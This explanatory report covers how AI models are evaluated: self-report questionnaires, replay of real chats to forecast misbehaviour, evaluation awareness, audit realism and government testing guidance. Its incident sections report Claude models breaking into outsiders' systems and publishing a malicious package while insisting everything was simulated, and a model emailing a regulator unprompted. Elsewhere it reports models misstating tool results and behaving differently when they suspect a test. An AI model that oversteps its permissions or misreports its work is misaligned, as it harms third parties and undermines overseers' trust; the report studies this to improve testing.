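The separate conversations may have had too little in common, because a temperature setting and a random seed give a model little identity to carry between them. Personas should give it more, and they did make the self-reports more consistent. Openness scores from matched conversations correlated at 0.01 without personas and 0.61 with them.

No model that had lost the correlation between self-report and behavior in separate conversations regained it. The correlation also fell in the two models that had kept it, from 0.65 to 0.40 in Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 0.66 to 0.50 in Llama 3.3 70B. For sycophancy, it rose only from −0.07 to 0.09. This agrees with the earlier experiment, where the agreeable character mainly changed the questionnaire answers. A company that gives its agent a careful, patient persona should therefore expect the agent to describe itself that way,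 but has to check its behavior separately.

### Questions written for language models

Both questionnaires were originally designed for people, and models' self-reports may be more accurate on one designed for models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about known language model behaviors, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers fell into five consistent groups, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

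To measure behavior, Contreras wrote 20 everyday requests and collected 2,500 responses to them. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of 300 responses, and three language models rated all 2,500. The last column of the table shows how well the human and model raters agreed about the 25 models.

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and ratings by models | Human ratings and ratings by models |
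|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The average correlation between self-report and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the human ratings can't explain a figure that low, because a perfect questionnaire could still have reached 0.55 to 0.78. Of the five traits, guardedness had the most reliable human ratings, so the models do differ in how cautious they are, but their self-reports didn't predict those differences. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

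Self-reports predicted behavior best for verbosity, though with 25 models the interval still includes zero. Self-reported verbosity also barely tracked how many words a model wrote (0.12).

For responsiveness, self-reports had a correlation of 0.53 with ratings from language models, but only 0.18 with human ratings of the same models. Checking a questionnaire only against a language model's ratings can therefore make it look more predictive than human ratings would. The correlation with the language models' ratings remained after Contreras controlled for length and formatting. With so few models, the difference between the two correlations is only just significant, so the result needs to be replicated.

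This study makes it less likely that the Big Five failed because of its human vocabulary. Naming a specific act may still help, because the study's items cover general habits ("I tend to") and not what the model will do in the next 20 rounds.

### What a questionnaire can replace

A questionnaire can't replace a behavioral test in deciding whether to deploy an agent. Self-reports of broad traits predicted almost nothing in any of these experiments. Answers about a specific act predicted behavior better, but mostly while the questions were still visible to the model. After the questions were removed, answers still predicted behavior in only a minority of models. A tester has to run the behavioral test anyway to learn whether a particular model is in that minority.

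Tasks like these are cheap to run. The main experiment by Kocielnik and colleagues, with both questionnaires and all four tasks, took about 103,000 model calls and cost around $200. The usual argument for questionnaires is their low cost, but they would save substantial money only where behavior is expensive to observe, as in long agent tasks.

Nobody has shown that self-reports predict how agents behave. The card game, the dilemmas and the everyday requests are all short and text-only, and none of them gives the model tools or lets an early mistake affect later steps. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) similarly criticizes earlier research because many tests of behavior still closely resembled questionnaires. A yes-or-no answer to a dilemma is much like a rating on a scale. If self-reports fail to predict even that answer, it would be surprising if they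 predicted what an agent does with a customer's account, but these experiments don't test that.

Some researchers observe choices that models then have to carry out, which is closer to the work agents do. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the ones they chose. In another setting, the models had free time with a command line and web search. The models strongly avoided questions when the asker wouldn't want to hear the honest answer, which matters for customer service.

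Questionnaires still show how a model will describe itself to users, and an odd answer can suggest a behavior to test. A retailer might ask its agent to rate how strongly it intends to check the amount before every refund, and look closer if the rating is low. The retailer shouldn't test less if the rating is high. The test should consist of simulated refunds, each in a new conversation that doesn't include the question.

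## Forecasting deployed behavior by replaying real conversations

Simulated refunds cover only the requests their author thought of, which may not be the ones customers make. A company whose product is already in use can draw better test cases from its records of past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI replays such conversations with an unreleased model to forecast how often it will misbehave. Self-reports predicted behavior poorly. With replay, the company observes the behavior itself and can check each forecast after release.

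### How replay works

The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehavior and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
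5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

For example, when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was tested on replayed conversations, 12.1 of every 100,000 replies falsely told users that it was working in the background. After release, the rate was 8.3 per 100,000.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the deployments of GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4. OpenAI removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, its coding tool Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so the results mainly concern ordinary chat. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies for 20 categories of behavior. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as hate speech, and the other nine include inventing a tool's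 results.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made without knowledge of the outcomes. The team registered them on March 6, 2026, before the model's release, along with three hypotheses: that replay would be more accurate than assuming each rate stayed the same as for the preceding model, that it would be more accurate than estimates from deliberately hard prompts, and that no new kind of misbehavior would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies. The team then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone looked at the outcomes. After seeing the results, it found and corrected two errors in the comparison figures.

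### Forecasts of direction

The usual alternative is to test models on hard prompts. OpenAI keeps sets of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and reports how often each new model fails on them. If a new model fails more often than the previous one, a reader would expect it to misbehave more after release.

Both methods cover nine categories of disallowed content across three model changes, which gives 27 comparisons. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of those 13 (92%), and hard prompts did so in 7 (54%).

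Three of the six misses for hard prompts concern extremist content. No model failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the hard-prompt method predicted no change, which counts as a wrong answer. Excluding those three cases, replay was right 9 times out of 10 and hard prompts 7 times. On the 14 smaller changes, replay was right 8 times and hard prompts 9 times. Replay therefore did better only on large changes, of which there were 13.

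### Forecasts of rates

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares predicted and actual rates across 60 forecasts, 20 categories for each of three models. The two rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 would typically be predicted as about 15 or 7.

The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others. The published rates for GPT-5.4 correlate at about 0.88 with the forecasts and at about 0.87 with the old rates for GPT-5.2. Using the old rates as the forecast would also have given a median error of about 1.5. The table shows six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

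| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, false statements about tools tripled, and replay predicted the increase almost exactly. But over all 20 categories, replay did not beat the preceding model's rates as a predictor (p = 0.66). It was closer in 11 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The registered score gives most weight to common behaviors, so a few categories determine the result. Excluding fabricated facts would have put replay ahead, while excluding false statements about tools would have put it much further behind.

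Williams and colleagues point out that replay did better than an assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favors replay because it includes only categories where the assumption has to be wrong, and nobody knows before release which those will be. Replay also did better than the rates estimated from hard prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but the team doesn't count this as confirmation because they corrected the data after seeing the outcomes.

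### The 21-fold miss

In calculator hacking, a model uses the browser tool as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. Replay predicted that this behavior would fall by about 85% with GPT-5.4, but it tripled, reaching 21 times the forecast.

To find the cause, the team used GPT-5.4 to replay real conversations that users had with GPT-5.4. This should have removed most of the error if the forecast had failed because users' requests had changed. The largest errors remained, so most of the error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real product. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects that it generated the replies through different software from the live product, and says it has since fixed this. This explanation is plausible, but testing it requires a forecast for another model.

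Calculator hacking also provides the only evidence about the third step, the search for new misbehavior. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated search would have found it before that model's release. This is encouraging, though the team ran the search in retrospect and the behavior was fairly common.

Replaying conversations can't reliably detect rare failures. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI puts the practical limit at about one in 200,000 messages and continues to use adversarial testing for rarer dangers. A smaller company with fewer conversations to replay can detect only much more common failures. If a retailer replays 10,000 conversations and finds no wrongful refund, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000.

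### Replay when the model uses tools

In a plain chat, the next reply depends only on the text so far. An agent's next step also depends on databases, files and websites, and these change. Suppose a retailer's old customer-service agent looked up an order before offering a refund, and the new agent checks the customer's other orders first. The record doesn't contain the results of that search. The retailer could let the new agent query the live database, but then an untested agent could issue real refunds, which is the harm the test should prevent.

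OpenAI's solution is to have another language model simulate the tools' responses. It tested this on about 120,000 records of its employees working with Codex, with GPT-5.5 as the new agent and GPT-5.4 as the simulator. The simulator had the record of the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a searchable collection of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. When a command needed only the code, the simulator could run it and return the real result.

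A separate GPT-5.4 judge then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation had no aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing. Replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself also produced rates of misbehavior close to the real ones.

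However, GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge, and a different judge might detect things that it misses. Simulated results can also look real without being correct. A believable but incorrect order total from a simulated database could cause an error that the live agent would never make, or hide one that it would. The sample contained only sessions for which OpenAI had kept the full state of the code, so a company that wants to replay an agent's work has to start saving such snapshots well before it needs them.

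### What outsiders can do with public chats

Conversations with ChatGPT are private, so outside evaluators can't repeat the main study, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats with each of three models. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. Using the forecasts to pick the better-behaved of two models was correct 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

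WildChat is much less useful for forecasting agent-like behavior. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) singles out six categories involving tools or longer tasks, such as lying about tools and misreporting whether a task is finished. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the sampled chats contain at most two user messages. Outsiders also can't see the models' full reasoning, but this mattered less, as hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misaligned behavior from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold.

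Researchers can also use public chats to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 flag anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool in which one language model invents a scenario, plays the user and the tools, and tries to draw out misbehavior. The two methods ranked these models in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.97), which is surprising because one uses short everyday chats and the other elaborate invented scenarios. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as giving in too easily. If so, we learn little about rare, serious faults from either method. They also worry that GPT-5.4, as an OpenAI model, might favor OpenAI's models. They checked this with a second OpenAI model,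 so the check can't settle the question.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

Replay should also cause less evaluation awareness, because real conversations don't look like tests. Researchers measure this awareness in several ways, and the results don't always agree.

One way to measure whether a model suspects it is being tested is to count how often it raises the possibility unprompted. Another is to show a model a record and ask whether it comes from a test. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, treat the first as a lower bound, since a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. They treat the second as closer to an upper bound, since a model that can spot a test when asked may never have considered the question during the task.

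Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six open models. At the best point in each model, it separated benchmark questions from real chats with an AUC above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. The models showed any sign of suspecting a test in at most 6.1% of their answers, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers those would be. A low rate of stated suspicion is therefore weak evidence that a model can't tell benchmark questions from real chats.

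Williams and colleagues compared real conversations with conventional tests, using GPT-5.2.

| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| A fresh copy of GPT-5.2, when asked, labels the record a test | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The reasoning considers the oversight process | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |

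Replayed conversations were close to real ones on all three measures, with a rate of 5.1% on the first and differences of at most 2.6-fold on the others. However, this was the easiest case for replay because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model continues from its predecessor's replies, and it might detect that their style differs from its own.

### Making invented tests more realistic

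Replay can't cover situations that haven't happened yet. Testers still have to invent scenarios for those, and the question is how realistic they can make the scenarios.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether models would sabotage safety research if they worked as assistants inside an AI company. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built the test on Petri but copied the tools and message formats of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They then checked separately whether the environment or the task revealed that it was a test. When the simulation ran ordinary coding tasks taken from the institute's own use of Claude Code, models could hardly distinguish the results from the real records. The best model, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But the models still recognized the sabotage scenarios as tests.

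So the environment was convincing, but the task revealed that it was a test. Across the scenarios with reasoning turned on, the early Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 17.1% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. The institute found no sabotage by any of the four models it tested, but it cautions that a model might refrain from sabotage when it thinks it could be caught.

Suspicion caused by the task is not always a flaw in the test. If a real request to retrain a model would look just as suspicious as the simulated one, the model's behavior in the test is still a fair sample of its behavior in deployment. Suspicion caused by a poorly simulated environment is a flaw, because it would not arise in deployment.

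Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make the environment more realistic automatically. Before each step of a Petri audit, the auditing model drafts several versions of its next action, and a copy of the tested model criticizes them and picks the one it judges most like real use. They measured realism by showing the tested model one audit and one real conversation and asking which was more realistic, so a perfect imitation would be chosen half the time.

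| Tested model | Audit wins, ordinary Petri | Audit wins, with criticism |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

Despite the improvement, the models still recognize most of the audits, and the two strongest recognize nearly all of them. The more an audit resembled ordinary work, the further it drifted from the behavior it was meant to test, especially when GPT-5.5 was the critic. Using the same amount of compute to run longer audits instead elicited more misbehavior.

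The realistic audits also found different faults. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. These steps mostly disappeared when the scenario included a person the model could contact. Sonnet 4.6 refused blunt harmful requests but complied more often when the harm was part of routine work. A retailer is more likely to encounter the second fault than the first.

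### Whether suspicion changes behavior

This effort is worthwhile only if models act differently when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) provides some evidence that they do. In this benchmark, six models face eleven laboratory and household tasks with a hidden hazard, such as making a buffer from two bottles that turn out to hold bleach and acid. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the others.

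This correlation may have another explanation in the benchmark's design. Each task comes in six settings, from a question about an imaginary robot to step-by-step control of a simulated arm. Across the models, suspicion was more common when the model gave a single answer (19% of episodes) than when it controlled the robot step by step (6%). Unsafe actions were less common with a single answer (21%) than with step-by-step control (43%).

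The difference between settings could produce a gap this large by itself. Suppose a model gives 440 single answers and controls the robot in 220 episodes. Using invented rates, say it suspects a test in 20% of the answers and 5% of the episodes, and acts unsafely in 20% of the answers and 70% of the episodes, whether or not it suspects a test. It would then act unsafely in 26% of the cases where it suspected a test and 39% of the others, even though suspicion had no effect.

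Suspicion of being tested can also lead a model to take the unsafe action. In one of Alt's episodes, DeepSeek's reasoning included a guess that the test was probably designed to have it pour the bleach into the acid, and it did. Alt sees no systematic effect of suspicion on the outcomes.

To show that suspecting a test changes a model's behavior, the tester has to vary that suspicion and keep everything else the same. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, added a note to every prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation. The models mentioned testing more often and the measured bias fell sharply, so being told about a test can change behavior. However, the note may have worked partly as a hint to be careful, and a model that forms its own suspicion might react differently. Heidari and colleagues instead strengthened the internal signal for "test"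 inside models. This made the models talk about tests more, but the experiment didn't measure whether they also behaved better.

### When a model takes the real world for a test

The usual worry is that a model behaves well because it thinks someone is testing it. In 2026, Anthropic found cases of the reverse, in which its models harmed real systems after being told they were in a simulation.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases in July, and the company found a fourth in August. In each, a Claude model had to find a hidden piece of information on a practice target. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the models broke into systems that belonged to outsiders. (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes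 these from an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, where the testers had provided internet access on purpose.)

Anthropic's first report took the models' written reasoning largely at face value and treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) retracts that interpretation. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside machines installed it, while the model kept writing that everything around it was simulated. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said that the evidence came from real systems only about 1% of the time.

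Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence to test for causation, not only correlation. The model's stated belief about whether its target was real turned out to be a poor guide to what would stop it. When the model was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs of a real system raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. It abandoned its original route only when the evidence included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet.

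Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise gave it permission. It accessed the company's system in 69% of replays. Proof that the company had existed for years made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the system forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and most of that access was harmless reading. A direct prohibition from the operator cut the rate to zero.

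Pre-release testing had missed the problem. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about what was real and had no permitted solution. It has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These rates are hard to interpret because the newer models did harm only after correctly concluding that the environment was simulated. A high rate therefore doesn't show whether a model would do the same to a real system.

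### Testing on both sides of the line

A model that suspects it is being tested can become more careful or more reckless, so a tester can't correct its score by assuming that it errs in one direction. More realistic tests help with a model that behaves well only when observed, but not with one that excuses harm whenever it can convince itself that nothing is real, since it may find more excuses as simulations improve. The safer standard requires an agent to treat a system as real unless it has good evidence otherwise, and to stay within its permissions either way.

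Testers can check this by repeating the same task and changing one cue at a time. A retailer could give its agent refund requests with no mention of testing, then repeat them with a note that the customers are simulated. If the agent approves refunds more freely the second time, its good conduct depends on a belief that could be wrong. Other versions could vary what the agent has permission to do, since that is what stopped Opus 4.7. The timing of an instruction also matters. In replays of the Mythos 5 incident, a reminder to stay within the task immediately stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, and 40% of the time when it came three steps earlier.

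None of these tests should rely on the agent's good behavior to contain it. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, there was no internet access according to the instructions, but nobody had made sure of it. The retailer has to confirm from outside the test that its copy of the database can't reach the payment system.

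## Official guidance on evaluating AI systems

In July 2026, government institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It recommends cutting off internet access that a test doesn't need, a precaution missing in Anthropic's incidents. NIST wrote two other official texts on evaluation: AI 800-2, a draft guide which the agency introduces in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and AI 800-3, the statistical report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The EU's rules for testing are in Appendix 3 of the Safety and Security chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

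| Text | Status | Main audience | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary draft, January 2026 | Technical staff at developers, deployers and outside evaluators | Automated benchmarks |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Published report, February 2026 | Evaluators, developers and buyers | Statistics of benchmark scores |
| Network guide | Voluntary guidance, July 2026 | Third-party evaluators | Running existing automated tests |
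| EU Code, Appendix 3 | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law, July 2025 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Tests for systemic risk |

NIST took comments on the draft of AI 800-2 until March 31, 2026, and no final version had appeared by early December. The Network's guide cites the draft and builds on it.

Of the four texts, only the EU's Code of Practice is tied to a law, so a company can ignore the other three without breaking one. Developers can follow the Code or show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The legal duties the Code covers have applied to new models since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding information, access to a model or its recall.

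### Validity, reproducibility and reporting

Appendix 3 of the Code requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result is correct for the test itself. A test lacks it if the grader passes an agent that does nothing. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), published two months before the Code, collects practices for achieving all three.

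Developers who sign the Code must also bring out a model's full abilities using state-of-the-art methods that match its expected use, such as scaffolds and tools, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). That seems to rule out testing only the bare model if customers will use it as an agent.

The Network concentrates on construct validity. It advises evaluators to define what they want to measure before running anything, state what the definition leaves out, justify their choice of tasks and read some of the items themselves. This is basic advice, but only about half of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed gave any evidence of construct validity.

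The Network also takes the sensible position that comparisons should always score every model the same way, but may use different prompts and settings if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best.

For reproducibility, the Network wants evaluators to keep complete logs of the tested model and any model that graded it, and to record the model version, the provider, the exact code version and all settings. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found much of this missing from papers on agent benchmarks. NIST's draft encourages evaluators to release transcripts, though it classes this as an emerging practice. But published test items can leak into training data, and some datasets are themselves dangerous. The Canadian institute therefore argues for openness about methods with "selective disclosure" of sensitive material, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions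 in AI measurement* (2026).

NIST and the Network both want evaluators to report error margins alongside scores. In its draft, NIST also asks evaluators to qualify their claims. According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the Network's members agreed that non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings.

Appendix 3 goes further by requiring qualified independent evaluators to assess the model, with access to such things as its internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A developer is exempt if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or if it can't find evaluators after "reasonable efforts". The second exemption is worrying because the developer has some control over how attractive the job is to evaluators.

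### Accuracy on a benchmark and accuracy beyond it

A score's error margin depends on what the score is supposed to describe. Keller and colleagues distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all the similar questions the benchmark could have contained.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions. A model always answers 60 of them correctly and gets each of the other 40 right half the time, so its benchmark accuracy is 80%. One run might give 77% or 83%, but the average over repeated runs will approach 80%. Its generalized accuracy remains uncertain, because another 100 questions might include 30 or 50 that the model gets right only half the time.

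Let p be the model's chance of success on a question, n the number of questions and r the number of runs per question. W is the average of p(1 − p), which measures luck within questions, and B is the variance of p between questions. The standard errors are

$$SE_{\text{benchmark}}=\sqrt{\frac{W}{nr}}\qquad SE_{\text{generalized}}=\sqrt{\frac{B}{n}+\frac{W}{nr}}$$

In the example, W is 0.10 and B is 0.06. Multiplying the standard errors by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margins.

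| Runs per question | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalized accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | ±6.2 points | ±7.8 points |
| 5 | ±2.8 points | ±5.5 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±4.8 points |

More runs can reduce the uncertainty in the benchmark score to almost zero, but they can't bring the other margin below 4.8 points. Lowering that minimum to 2.4 points would take 400 questions.

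Benchmark accuracy is the right measure for a team that reruns the same tasks after every change to check whether anything broke. A retailer needs at least generalized accuracy, because it cares about customers who aren't in the benchmark.

### The analysis of 22 models

Keller and colleagues applied this to 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning problems) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). NIST's *New Report* summarizes the results. The usual formula divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. The resulting margin is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. In the example above, it would be ±7.8 points after one run instead of the correct ±6.2. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without good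 evidence that they differ on similar questions.

The team also tried a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question, much as item response theory does. On GPQA-Diamond it gave similar accuracy estimates with narrower margins of error. This added precision depends on extra assumptions about the data, such as how difficulty varies between questions, though the method offers some ways to check them.

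Chemistry questions were estimated to be particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' labels ("undergraduate", "graduate", "expert") had little to do with each question's estimated difficulty.

Two parts of BIG-Bench Hard show why the split between B and W matters. A subset of the models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, their results were more consistent on each question but varied more between questions. By the formulas above, extra runs would narrow the margin more on the logic problems, and extra questions would narrow it more on the table problems.

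"Generalized" here covers only other questions of the same kind, and it assumes that the benchmark's questions resemble a random sample of them. It doesn't cover a change of scaffold, though generalizability theory can include one. On several agent benchmarks, the scaffold mattered more than the number of tasks. None of the three benchmarks discussed here tests agents.

The Network's advice on tuning is hard to apply to small benchmarks. Evaluators who adjust prompts to improve a model's score should report results only on items they didn't use for tuning, because they may have fitted the prompts to the items they did use. The Network suggests tuning on 70% to 80% of the items and reporting on the rest, which would leave 10 to 15 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks for reporting. By the same calculation as before, an agent that scored 80% on those tasks in a single run would have a margin of roughly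 ±20 to ±25 points, compared with ±11 for all 50. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of tuning items matters more. For small agent benchmarks, it would be better to tune on separate tasks and keep the whole benchmark for the final result.

### What the guidance leaves out

The Network's guide covers existing automated tests, most of which measure abilities. It excludes evaluations of agents, tests of dispositions (which it calls propensities), attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps its users, and the interpretation of results.

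These parts matter most when deciding whether to deploy an agent. An evaluator could follow every step in the guide and give a retailer a score of 82%, with full logs and a proper margin of error, but the guide wouldn't help the retailer decide whether 82% is good enough or find out how often the agent exceeds its authority when a customer gets angry.

The omissions are deliberate, and the Network says that many of its practices apply to agents too. For what those practices don't cover, it refers readers to AI 800-2, to an example protocol from the evaluation group METR, and to two papers mentioned earlier, by Rabanser and colleagues on agent reliability and by Zhu and colleagues on faulty benchmarks. The Network's members have tested agents together, in the third joint exercise listed in Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise*, but they haven't yet agreed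 how to test complete systems. According to AISI, the next set of best practices will pay particular attention to agents.

On interpreting results, the French institute INESIA advises evaluators, in an essay that AISI summarizes, to settle first which decision a test will inform, who will make it, and which results would change the next step. A retailer might decide in advance that its agent needs human approval if it makes more than one wrongful refund in 1,000 simulated requests. The retailer then knows roughly how many tests to run, and a disappointing result is harder to explain away. The Network's glossary similarly describes preregistration, in which evaluators fix their plans before they get the model, as best practice.

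NIST has begun to fill some of the other gaps. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) presents a draft method for building an assessment around an organization's own goals, and explicitly includes agents. This is closer to what a retailer needs than a guide to running public benchmarks. Comments closed on October 6. In November the agency published another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much a system improves what people can do. ("SI" stands for "superintelligence". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that a September executive order requires agencies to use this term instead of "AI".) A March report by NIST (2026) on monitoring after deployment mostly collects gaps and open questions, including repeated calls for more guidance.

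### The request for reliability measures

The Princeton group that proposed the twelve reliability metrics wants NIST to make reliability part of AI 800-2. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that NIST's own AI Risk Management Framework treats "valid and reliable" as the basis of every other quality of trustworthy AI. But NIST's draft concentrates on capabilities and presents the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

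The group asks NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to add robustness tests like the group's own. Reports would give the variation between runs for each task, the worst outcomes and the severity of failures. Evaluators would also state whether a claim concerns an agent that a person supervises or one that acts alone, since 90% accuracy might be enough with supervision but far too low without it.

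There are strong reasons to repeat runs and report worst-case results, whether or not one accepts the group's scoring system. The twelve scores are less well supported, because NIST's framework defines reliability over "a given time interval" and none of the scores measures a failure rate over time.

The comment also reports that predictability scores improved for nearly every agent when the group removed τ-bench tasks with known grading errors. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Evaluators therefore need to fix a benchmark's grading errors before they use it to judge whether an agent's confidence matches its accuracy.

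NIST hasn't responded publicly. It said from the start that it didn't plan to publish the comments, so the final version will be the first sign of whether it accepted any of them. The closest thing to an official response is that the Network recommends the group's paper as reading, without requiring anything. Another submission, The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), asks NIST to address evaluation for certification, because regulators and insurers increasingly rely on the results. That would make the guidance more relevant to actual decisions.

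### NIST's blind tests

If guidance tells evaluators to keep their test items private, they then have to persuade others that the test is fair. NIST addresses this by running the tests itself. In July 2026 it launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), in which developers volunteer their models for testing on data they have never seen.

PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes two ways to take part in the program. Researchers can contribute a dataset and a task, and NIST tests leading models on them. Developers can submit a model and see how it compares with competitors across the whole collection. The program will grow in four phases, starting with a few outside models and tasks.

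This protects well against contamination, and an agency that doesn't sell models can hold the answers more neutrally than a developer can. FrontierMath lacked that neutrality because OpenAI could see many of the problems.

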